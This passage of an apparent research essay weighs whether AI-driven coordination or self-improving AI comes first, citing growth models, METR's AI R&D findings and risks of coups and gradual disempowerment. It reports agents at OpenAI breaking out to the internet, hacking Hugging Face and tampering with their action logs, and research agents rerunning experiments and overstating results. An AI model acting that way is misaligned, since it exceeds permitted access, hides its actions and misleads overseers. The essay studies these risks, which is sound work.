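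The outlook for growth would be better if agents became more productive in larger groups, as in the supercooperative regime. Ord considers a weak version, in which each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Each researcher in a group of a million would then achieve twice as much as each one in a group of a thousand. Growth would keep accelerating but would not become infinite in finite time. Ord warns that even slight duplication of work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily cancel this effect.

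### Published estimates

Growth accelerates when λ/β is above 1, and researchers can estimate this ratio from historical data. If technology and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the ratio is the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in recent years AI efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year and research staff by about 0.86, both in logarithmic units. Tadepalli compares the resulting ratio, 1.07, with earlier estimates from several areas of computing.

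| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

All but one of the ranges include 1, so the data can't show whether the loop would accelerate. The illustrative values above correspond to ratios of 0.67 and 1.33, both well within the spread.

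These estimates also give only the ratio of λ to β. A field may progress slowly because it has run out of easy ideas or because its researchers repeat one another's work, and the historical record looks much the same in both cases. But how much better coordination could raise the ratio depends on which is true. Suppose the true ratio is 1.07. If λ is now 0.5, β is about 0.47, and better coordination that raised λ to 0.8 would lift the ratio to 1.71. If λ is already 0.9, β is about 0.84, and even perfect coordination would lift the ratio only to 1.19.

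Yudkowsky thinks human science gains remarkably little from extra scientists, and how far λ could rise also depends on why. One explanation is that discoveries build on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, however many engineers were available, and AI copies would face the same problem. Another is that human institutions waste talent, for instance because a few leaders' attention limits what everyone else can do. Yudkowsky favours explanations of the second kind, which AI might escape, but admits he is no expert on the sociology of science.

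Tadepalli's more basic objection is that, under the standard equation, enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Good coordination would let the students divide up the work, but it might not give any of them Radford's ideas.

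### Computing power, experiments and time

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore replaces L in the equation with a combination of research labour and computing power. The outcome depends on how easily each can substitute for the other. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month, and each advance requires a fixed number of experiments. Even a million perfectly coordinated copies could not speed up progress, and with a β of 0.6 the growth rate would fall by about a third each time efficiency doubled. If careful thought could replace most experiments, the loop could continue.

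Coordination would help in either case by stopping two teams from running the same experiment. But when experiments are the bottleneck, this gain is limited too. If a third of the experiments are duplicates, replacing them with new ones gives the company at most 1.5 times as many useful experiments. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how easily computing power and labour substitute for each other range from not at all to quite easily.

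Tasks that AI can't do also limit growth. Suppose AI does half of all research tasks instantly and people do the rest. If no task can make up for another, output doubles because people can spend all their time on their half, just as it does when coordination becomes free. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, output could rise about sixfold. Output can rise further only if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks.

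An explosion therefore requires AI both to get cheaper to run and to take on new tasks fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists other possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of data. Its researchers do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

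Every trip around the loop also takes time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a leading AI model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Ord shows that if the loop can't get shorter than some minimum, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date. If each trip also improves AI by a constant percentage, growth speeds up for a while and then settles at a new exponential rate, which could still be far faster than today's.

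Better coordination could shorten the hand-overs within each trip but not the training run in the middle. If a trip takes four months, with three spent on training and one on hand-overs, instant hand-overs would save a quarter of the time.

Better coordination may help the slower loops more. Forethought estimates about a 50 percent chance that better software alone would sustain an acceleration. The chance rises to about 75 percent if AI also improves chip technology, and to about 90 percent if AI and robots build the chips as well. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. One company can improve its software largely by itself, whereas making more and better chips involves mines, equipment makers and factories in several countries. Better coordination could remove many of the delays between them, though each new factory would still take time to build.

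## Which comes first, better coordination or self-improving AI

When tailcalled placed a coordination phase between the AI of the time and an intelligence explosion, language models were only just becoming useful at work. Nearly four years later, there is enough evidence to test that order but not to settle it. Researchers disagree about which comes first, and some expect neither explosion.

### Four expectations

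Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* compares three paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and superintelligent systems appear in a world that AI has so far changed little. In a "turbocharged economy", AI takes on increasingly large tasks in many industries, research of all kinds speeds up with people still involved, and an intelligence explosion begins only later. On the "epistemics first" path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works in the background of systems people already use, and more capable agents are added to those systems as they become available.

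Epistemics first is the closest of the three to a coordination explosion, and Forethought leans towards it. Forethought expects buggy experiments, then applications that change how people interact about as much as social media did, and finally something comparable to literacy or liberal democracy. Today's AI already seems close to what this would take. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so AI well short of superintelligence should change a great deal. Adoption could be quick because companies can build AI into products people already have, as email providers did with spam filters. Forethought calls its answer tentative but is more confident that the order matters.

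The research group Epoch AI expects something more like the turbocharged economy. Forethought cites Epoch AI's essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* as an argument for roughly that order. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains the reasoning, using Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, as an example. Leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- or fourfold a year and their revenue four- or fivefold. While that lasts, revenue from existing chips pays for more chips, and nobody has to discover a better algorithm. Robots would extend this loop to physical work. According to 80,000 Hours, Epoch AI's models imply growth of 30 percent a year if a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. People who hold this view expect the change to take 5 to 20 years.

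*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-improvement could come early. It suggests that AI companies may automate their own research and development (R&D) before most other work, because AI R&D happens mainly on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies have better data on it than on anyone else's work. The 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

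OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person up to a working day. Once models reach expert level, the company could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could then become ten times faster within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared.

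That calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord's range for teams of agents was only 0.5 to 0.7. If λ is 0.6 and its ratio to β stays the same, the same method gives about three years. An explosion at that speed would still be extraordinary, but it would leave more time for other changes alongside it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal".

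A related school calls AI a "social technology". An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute compares language models with markets and bureaucracies, which also summarise a complicated world so that people can act on it, markets through prices and bureaucracies through statistics. The Industrial Revolution needed both steam engines and such ways of organising people, and the essay treats AI as a further stage of the same long change.

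This comes close to tailcalled's idea, since it describes AI mainly as a means of organising people. But it doesn't predict that an intelligence explosion will follow, or even that coordination will improve overall. AI would ease some problems of organisation, worsen others and create new ones. One new problem is that developers train models for good average performance, which makes them worse at rare cases, and a model may give no sign that it can't handle a case.

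### What the order depends on

Forethought lists five factors that affect which change comes first. The table applies them to the two candidates.

| Factor | Better coordination across society | AI that does AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical requirements | Models can already find and pass on information, but often misjudge who needs it | Models must choose good research questions as well as write code |
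| Attention and investment | Most products serve one person at a time | Leading AI companies openly aim for it |
| Time from invention to effect | Very many organisations have to change how they work | A company can put a new model to work on its own research almost at once |
| Whether one implies the other | A good coordination tool need not be a good researcher | AI that could run a research project could probably run other projects |
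| Deliberate effort | Funders could speed it up | Governments could slow it down |

AI research has the advantage in investment and in how quickly new tools are put to use. Forethought's case for epistemics coming first rests largely on the technical requirements. It holds only if coordination tools are within reach while AI systems that can do AI research are still some way off. tailcalled's argument had the same basis.

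### The mistake about hacking

tailcalled left room for a coordination phase by supposing that language models would not become good at hacking. This was wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

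The commenter who compared code to chess had a good point, because a model can practise endlessly when a computer can check each attempt. A computer can also check much of AI research, such as whether a program runs faster or a model's score goes up.

Coordination gives slower and vaguer feedback. If a system sends Ana's fix to the wrong developer, nobody may notice for weeks, and a company may need years to learn whether a reorganisation was a good idea. So the important difference seems to be whether a computer can check the work, which favours AI research over coordination.

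The abilities to hack and to coordinate can also emerge together. Chan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately on tests of hacking skill. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Although nobody had asked them to coordinate, they evidently did so well enough to cause serious trouble.

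### Good engineers, poor researchers

AI has taken over much of the engineering in AI research. In Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

Models can also complete longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

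Newer models can help people work faster. In the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

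AI does much worse when it has to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen that method, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by reusing older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

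Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and both overstated their results. A company that relied on such models for research would have to check everything they reported. Two newer models, which had probably seen the published method in training, still failed to match it fully, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too. But Owen and Bye found that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so this result may soon be out of date.

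In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. They did all the engineering without help. The original authors reviewed the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

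These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. But in dozens of rounds of their own reviews, the agents never judged their papers good enough to accept. They responded by adding caveats to weak findings instead of changing the research. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model and set of tools and saw nearly all the same failures.

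Many of these are failures of management. A good project manager notices that there is time and money left, takes criticism seriously and abandons a hopeless plan. Team Agent's mistakes at Google showed a similar lack of judgement. If the same weakness limits both research and coordination, a model without it could improve both at about the same time.

METR found a similar gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

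### Twice the pace at Anthropic

AI can speed up research while people choose the questions. The best evidence of the size of this speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the current acceleration, and METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it.

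In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster software research must go for AI progress to double. AI capability depends on the amount of computing power used for training and on how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three to bring the total to four, so software research must go three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

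Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If computing power matters as much as labour, the speed of software research grows with the square root of labour, so making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

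Cotra stresses that this is like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. It is much better than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate with each other. With a λ of 0.5, Anthropic would need a hundred times as many for the same effect. AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic largely by letting each person do more, which avoids much of the coordination problem.

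The figures are uncertain, though. Before METR published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. On METR's main public measure, a benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

Writing more code also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of the work can't save more time than that part took. According to a discussion of an estimate by Kwa, a METR researcher, people who had spent half their time coding could therefore at most double their useful output. If they write eight times as much code, much of it probably tests ideas they would once have thought too unpromising to try.

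Doubling the pace of progress also isn't an explosion, since the pace might stay at its new level. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the finding as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. The doubling counts against the view that progress can't speed up unless the supply of computing power for experiments grows faster. But a shortage of computing power could still hold research back later, and Davidson thinks the outcome "could go either way".

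Forecasters had mostly expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Competence has outrun coordination

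So far, AI has become competent much faster than it has improved coordination. Individuals and very small teams have sped up enormously, but their companies have not, and adding agents to a team still brings diminishing returns. In Imas and colleagues' terms, AI in 2026 is moving towards the supercompetent regime faster than the supercooperative one. AI also still has much room to become more competent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

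AI research has sped up at one company before coordination has visibly changed society, which is roughly the reverse of what tailcalled predicted. Researchers test competence all the time and hardly measure coordination, so they could have missed some gains in coordination. But a change on the scale of literacy, or even of social media, would be hard to miss.

If organisations change slowly, self-improving AI is more likely to come first. Kapoor and colleagues use slow organisational change to argue against people who expect superintelligence to transform society quickly, but it is an even bigger problem for a coordination explosion, which consists of organisations changing how they work. Anthropic could double its pace by changing only itself, and its staff build AI for a living, whereas a coordination explosion also needs hospitals, councils and building firms to change.

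There may also not be much time. Chan and colleagues extrapolate recent trends to suggest that by mid-2028 AI could complete AI research projects that last several months. Cotra's naive extrapolation from METR's finding gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

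Coordination would come first only if something delayed self-improvement more than it delayed coordination. A shortage of computing power for experiments could do this, since passing Ana's fix to Ben requires no experiments. A law that paused AI research but let people keep using existing models could also do it. A lack of judgement in the models probably would not, because coordination needs judgement too.

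### How the phases could overlap

Forethought doesn't expect these changes to happen in separate phases. Several can build up at once and at different speeds, so it orders them by when each passes some important threshold.

Better coordination and self-improving AI are likely to overlap most inside AI companies. A company with AI agents equivalent to 20 million researchers would have to divide up their work, prevent them from repeating one another's experiments and decide whose results to trust. The largest effort so far used about 10,000 agents, and people did some of the coordinating. An AI company therefore has a strong reason to improve coordination among its agents before or during an intelligence explosion, even if nobody outside the company benefits until later.

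Society might then get its coordination tools after the intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes this view, listing tools for "unprecedented levels of coordination" among the things that rapid technological progress could produce, along with new medicines and material abundance. A coordination explosion could still happen in this case, but as a result of the intelligence explosion.

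The two changes could also alternate. A hospital might use today's models to share what its staff know, benefit modestly and then stop improving because the models are often wrong about what matters. Faster AI research might fix that two years later. Historians could reasonably disagree about which change came first, because coordination would have begun to improve before AI research sped up but would have changed the hospital's work substantially only afterward.

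### How to tell which is ahead

Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software is becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Most of this information exists only inside the companies. Epoch AI has broken AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current models automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings would show whether AI is starting to choose questions and interpret results as well as do engineering.

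Nothing comparable exists for coordination, but researchers could adapt some of the same methods.

| Measurement | Sign that self-improvement is ahead | Sign that coordination is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace of AI progress when spending and staff grow at their usual rates | Keeps rising | Stays level |
| Share of AI-run research projects that experts accept | Rises quickly | Stays near zero |
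| Time for a solution to reach the next person who needs it, in many industries | Hardly changes | Falls sharply |
| Speed-up of whole teams compared with that of individuals | Much smaller | At least as large |

The last row would be the most direct test of whether coordination lags behind competence. METR's pilot gave different models to individuals. A follow-up could give them to whole teams, on a task that nobody can finish alone. Suppose individuals with the newer model again need 4.4 hours to do what used to take eight, but teams of ten need seven hours. The individuals would be 1.8 times as fast and the teams only 1.1 times, so most of the individual gain would be lost when people work together.

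To measure the tool's effect on a whole company, researchers would have to give it to everyone in randomly chosen departments and compare them with departments that didn't have it. The Copilot trial spread the tool too thinly for this comparison. Researchers would also have to wait long enough for people to change their habits, and by then the company would probably be using a newer model.

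## How a coordination phase would change a later intelligence explosion

The evidence so far suggests that AI research will speed up before coordination does, but a shortage of computing power or a legal pause could still reverse the order. An intelligence explosion would then begin in a world where companies shared knowledge well, large groups of AI agents worked together reliably and bargaining took almost no effort. Better teamwork among AI researchers could make the explosion faster by raising λ. A coordination phase could also change what sort of system becomes superintelligent and how ready society is for it. Some writers think such a phase could end in catastrophe before any intelligence explosion began.

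### A superintelligence made of many agents

I. J. Good imagined a single ultraintelligent machine. *From AGI to ASI* describes how a large group of AI systems could be smarter than a capable person even if no individual system is. Its informal standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system more capable than large organisations of people. It sets out four routes from human-level AI to ASI, which can run in parallel: larger models, new kinds of AI, recursive self-improvement, and coordination among many agents. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), by the paper's first-named author, also lists coordination and self-improvement separately.

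On the coordination route, an automated company might develop plans that no single agent in it knows in full, just as a research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone. Someone might design such a group of agents, or it might grow out of a market in which agents buy services from one another. It could also be far more centralised than a human organisation. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people a day and needs layers of managers to reach the rest, whereas an AI chief executive might talk to every employee.

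According to the paper, human groups do better than individuals mainly because their members work at the same time and different specialists contribute different things. AI agents clearly have the first advantage, but it's not known whether copies of one model can have the second. The early evidence isn't encouraging. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, thirty debating copies gave fewer than two agents' worth of distinct answers.

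In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, as major transitions in the history of life have been. They think human-level AI itself may arrive as a society of agents.

A companion article, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), argues from history that earlier leaps in intelligence were new ways of thinking together, rather than improvements in individual brains. It holds that primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, and that language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't have to understand the economy that the accounts helped to run.

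Evans and colleagues also found something like a social process inside single models. When DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B worked on hard problems, their written reasoning contained debates between different points of view, although nobody had trained them to do this. The researchers then strengthened this pattern and concluded from the results that the debates were a cause of the models' accuracy.

This supports the idea that reasoning benefits from disagreement, but it is weak evidence that an intelligence explosion would come from many agents working together. A single model produced each debate, and a model that can generate opposing views itself has less need for other agents. We also can't infer much about speed from the historical argument. People spoke for many thousands of years before anyone wrote, but an AI agent can start copies of itself almost immediately, so a social explosion could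 still be sudden.

Evans and colleagues object to the traditional picture of one godlike mind partly because it leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. But the tradition also covers well-coordinated groups, which Yudkowsky meant to include when he chose the word "agency" over "agent". Some of the policies would also work in both cases. For example, a limit on computing power would restrict a million agents as much as one enormous model.

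### Where one explosion ends and the other begins

If a superintelligence can be a well-coordinated group, then a coordination explosion among AI agents might itself be an intelligence explosion. *From AGI to ASI* describes how this could happen through "Cooperative RSI" (recursive self-improvement). A group that divides its work more efficiently frees up resources to spend on more agents and narrower specialities, which free up more resources in turn. The paper's human example is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with every relevant textbook.

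Specialisation can raise a company's output without making any single agent smarter. Suppose a company uses 100 agents that each do a bit of everything. After dividing up the work, it needs only 80 of them for the same output, and putting the other 20 to work in the same way raises output by a quarter. If every later round of specialisation also saves a fifth of the agents, output grows more than ninefold in ten rounds. If each round instead saves half as large a share as the one before, output levels off at about 1.5 times its starting level.

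Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic. According to the paper, specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, sometimes no more than a different set of instructions, and most of their gains come from working in parallel. The paper leaves open whether Cooperative RSI will matter much, with unresolved arguments on both sides.

The two explosions are hard to separate by what the work produces, because agents that improve their own teamwork have created a more capable AI system, even if they only meant to run a supply chain better. It may be more useful to ask what would happen if one source of improvement stopped. If a law froze every AI model but let companies reorganise their agents, and AI capability kept accelerating, coordination would be driving it. If companies could instead train new models but had to keep organising them in the same ways, any acceleration would come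 from the familiar loop in which AI designs better AI.

By this test, the familiar loop still seems to matter much more than coordination. Brown credited teamwork with at most 10 percent of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and the model with most of the rest. Forethought also leaves coordination out of its three feedback loops (software, chip technology and chip production), though methods for organising agents could reasonably count as software.

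A coordination explosion among people is easy to tell apart from an intelligence explosion, because people can coordinate better, for example by settling a neighborhood dispute over late-night music, without producing a better AI system.

The difference would matter a good deal for AI safety testing. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes Bratton and colleagues, who locate a network's intelligence in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect its agents. If they are right, a company could test each of its models separately, find them all safe and still release a dangerous system. Neely, who advises organisations on AI governance, concludes that one named person should answer for the whole system, including how its parts fit together.

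Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They compare today's main method, correcting each model's behaviour through human feedback, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt it can work for billions of agents. An institution such as a court instead depends on well-defined roles for the judge, the lawyers and the jury, whoever fills them.

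A coordination phase would let people find out which of these institutions work while the agents were still weak enough to correct. But institutions that work for weak agents may fail for strong ones. Courts work partly because a judge who takes bribes can lose the job or go to prison, and it isn't clear what would deter an agent that can copy itself.

### Time to prepare

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, it imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 running ten times as fast. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much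 riskier choice.

Technology would speed up, but people's thinking and institutions' timetables would not speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. The paper compares the mismatch to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Procedure also requires some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be one reason a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results.

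AI that helps people coordinate could shorten some of these delays but not others. Suppose a law takes three years, two for consultation and bargaining and one for fixed notice periods and votes. If technology is moving ten times as fast, thirty years' worth of change happens in that time. If AI makes the consultation and bargaining ten times faster, the law takes 1.2 years and only twelve years' worth of change happens, which is a big improvement but still leaves the law badly out of date.

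The paper argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion, partly because people can agree more easily while nobody knows who will come out ahead. In the same way, Carla's street could more easily adopt a noise scheme before anyone knew which nights would matter to them. The paper recommends building AI tools for forecasting, deal-making and advice now, so that they are in wide use when the explosion starts, as they would be on Forethought's epistemics-first path.

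The most valuable of these agreements might be one to slow AI development down. Suppose two AI companies would both rather pause than race, but each would like best to carry on in secret while the other pauses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs from the cap game will do: 3 for cheating on a company that pauses, 2 each for a joint pause and 1 each for a race. Now suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability q, and the other company then resumes its research in time to make it a race. A cheat gets 3(1 − q) + q on average, compared with 2 for keeping to the pause, so cheating doesn't pay if q is at least one half. In general, the inspectors need:

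q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Better information handling could raise q. An AI system might detect a secret research project by comparing chip sales, electricity use and job advertisements. AI delegates that forget what they have seen could inspect a company without revealing its secrets.

But the same tools could help competitors race. If well-coordinated agents could turn a short lead into a decisive one, the reward for cheating might rise from 3 to 6, and inspectors would then have to catch 80 percent of cheating instead of 50 percent. With a reward of 11, they would have to catch 90 percent. A coordination phase makes a pause easier to keep only if detection improves fast enough to offset the larger reward.

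A coordination phase might speed up the race towards an intelligence explosion before the competitors could agree to inspections. A company can use AI coordination tools internally whenever it likes, and its staff mostly want the same thing. Inspections require agreement between rivals, who want different things. AI should reduce miscoordination before it resolves conflict, as Hammond and colleagues' distinction between the two suggests, so each competitor would become better organised before they could all strike a deal. Governments or charities could change that order by paying for inspection tools early, since the competitors have less reason to.

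Preparation also includes checks within a country. Evans and colleagues propose that government AI systems should audit those of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI might look for discrimination in a firm's hiring software, and a court's AI might check whether a government's risk assessments met constitutional standards. They contrast this with a financial regulator using spreadsheets to look for collusion between AI traders. AI audits could work well where a regulator already has the legal right to see the records. They would work less well if the labour department rented its AI from the firm it was auditing, because both systems might miss the same problems and the firm could end the contract.

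### Fewer people who can refuse

Better coordination could also help a small group take over a country, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers and officials, who could stop them if enough refused. AI systems could do much of this work instead. The paper's main concerns are AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders, loyalties secretly trained into a system, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

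A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. If it needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI staff replace all but 20 of them, that chance rises to 82 percent.

Surveillance has depended on large staffs too. Suppose ten million people each write 2,000 words of messages a day. At 250 words a minute, one person could read 60 people's messages in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take about 167,000 staff. An AI system would need to read about 30 billion tokens, roughly what OpenAI generates in under five minutes. Karnofsky imagined this leap in surveillance.

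Resistance is a coordination problem as well, and AI could help with it. Many people who would join a general strike stay at work because they expect few others to join. An AI system could collect private promises to strike if a million others did, and announce the strike only once it had enough. Whether this would work depends largely on who controls the system, because a government that could read the promises as they came in would know whom to arrest before the strike began.

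The plotters would also need AI that obeyed them. In tests, the Avalon agents left a human committee in control and almost always refused to sign a falsified safety report. But the wrongdoing in those tests was fairly easy to recognise. Plotters might divide a coup into tasks that each looked harmless, or train an agent until it stopped refusing.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose power without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can withhold what they provide. If AI supplied the labour, and taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages, institutions would have less reason to serve people.

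Andrew Critch described a version of this in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his scenario, companies automate their management and increasingly trade with other automated companies. Competition pushes them all to grow, and together they eventually use up resources that people need to survive. No single company or AI system intends this, so correcting any one of them wouldn't prevent it.

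Better coordination between agents could make this more likely, because companies would lose more business by waiting for people. Suppose the agents of ten hospital suppliers can settle a contract in a minute, while an eleventh supplier needs a day for a manager to approve it. Hospitals will tend to buy from the ten. The eleventh supplier will then lose business unless it removes the manager from the process, as the others did, even if it has nothing against human managers.

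People would not necessarily lose control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way of regaining it. The paper points out that delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, since people may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

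Those conditions give a practical test. A hospital that lets agents run its appointments has lost little if its staff could take over again within a week. But if nobody there remembers how, the agents hold the only records, and every supplier deals only with agents, the hospital's legal right to switch back is of little use. Reversal would be harder still if all hospitals had made the same change, since none could borrow experienced staff from another. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that essential institutions that share the same models may fail at the same time.

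One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that states already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, which shows that votes can protect people who have no economic power. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and a country where almost nobody worked would be new. It would also matter whether citizens could still organise. If patients had the coordination tools that help suppliers do without managers, those tools could help them act together and insist that a person remain in charge.

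### AIs that cooperate better than people do

Hostile AI systems might be able to overpower people without being smarter than them. Kaj Sotala argued on LessWrong in 2012 that a "co-operative explosion" would be dangerous even if an intelligence explosion proved impossible. In evolution, organisms have repeatedly joined into larger units called superorganisms, such as animals made of cells and colonies made of wasps. These units could specialise and often outcompeted organisms that lived alone. Sotala thought new technology could create superorganisms more cohesive than any human group, with values quite different from ours.

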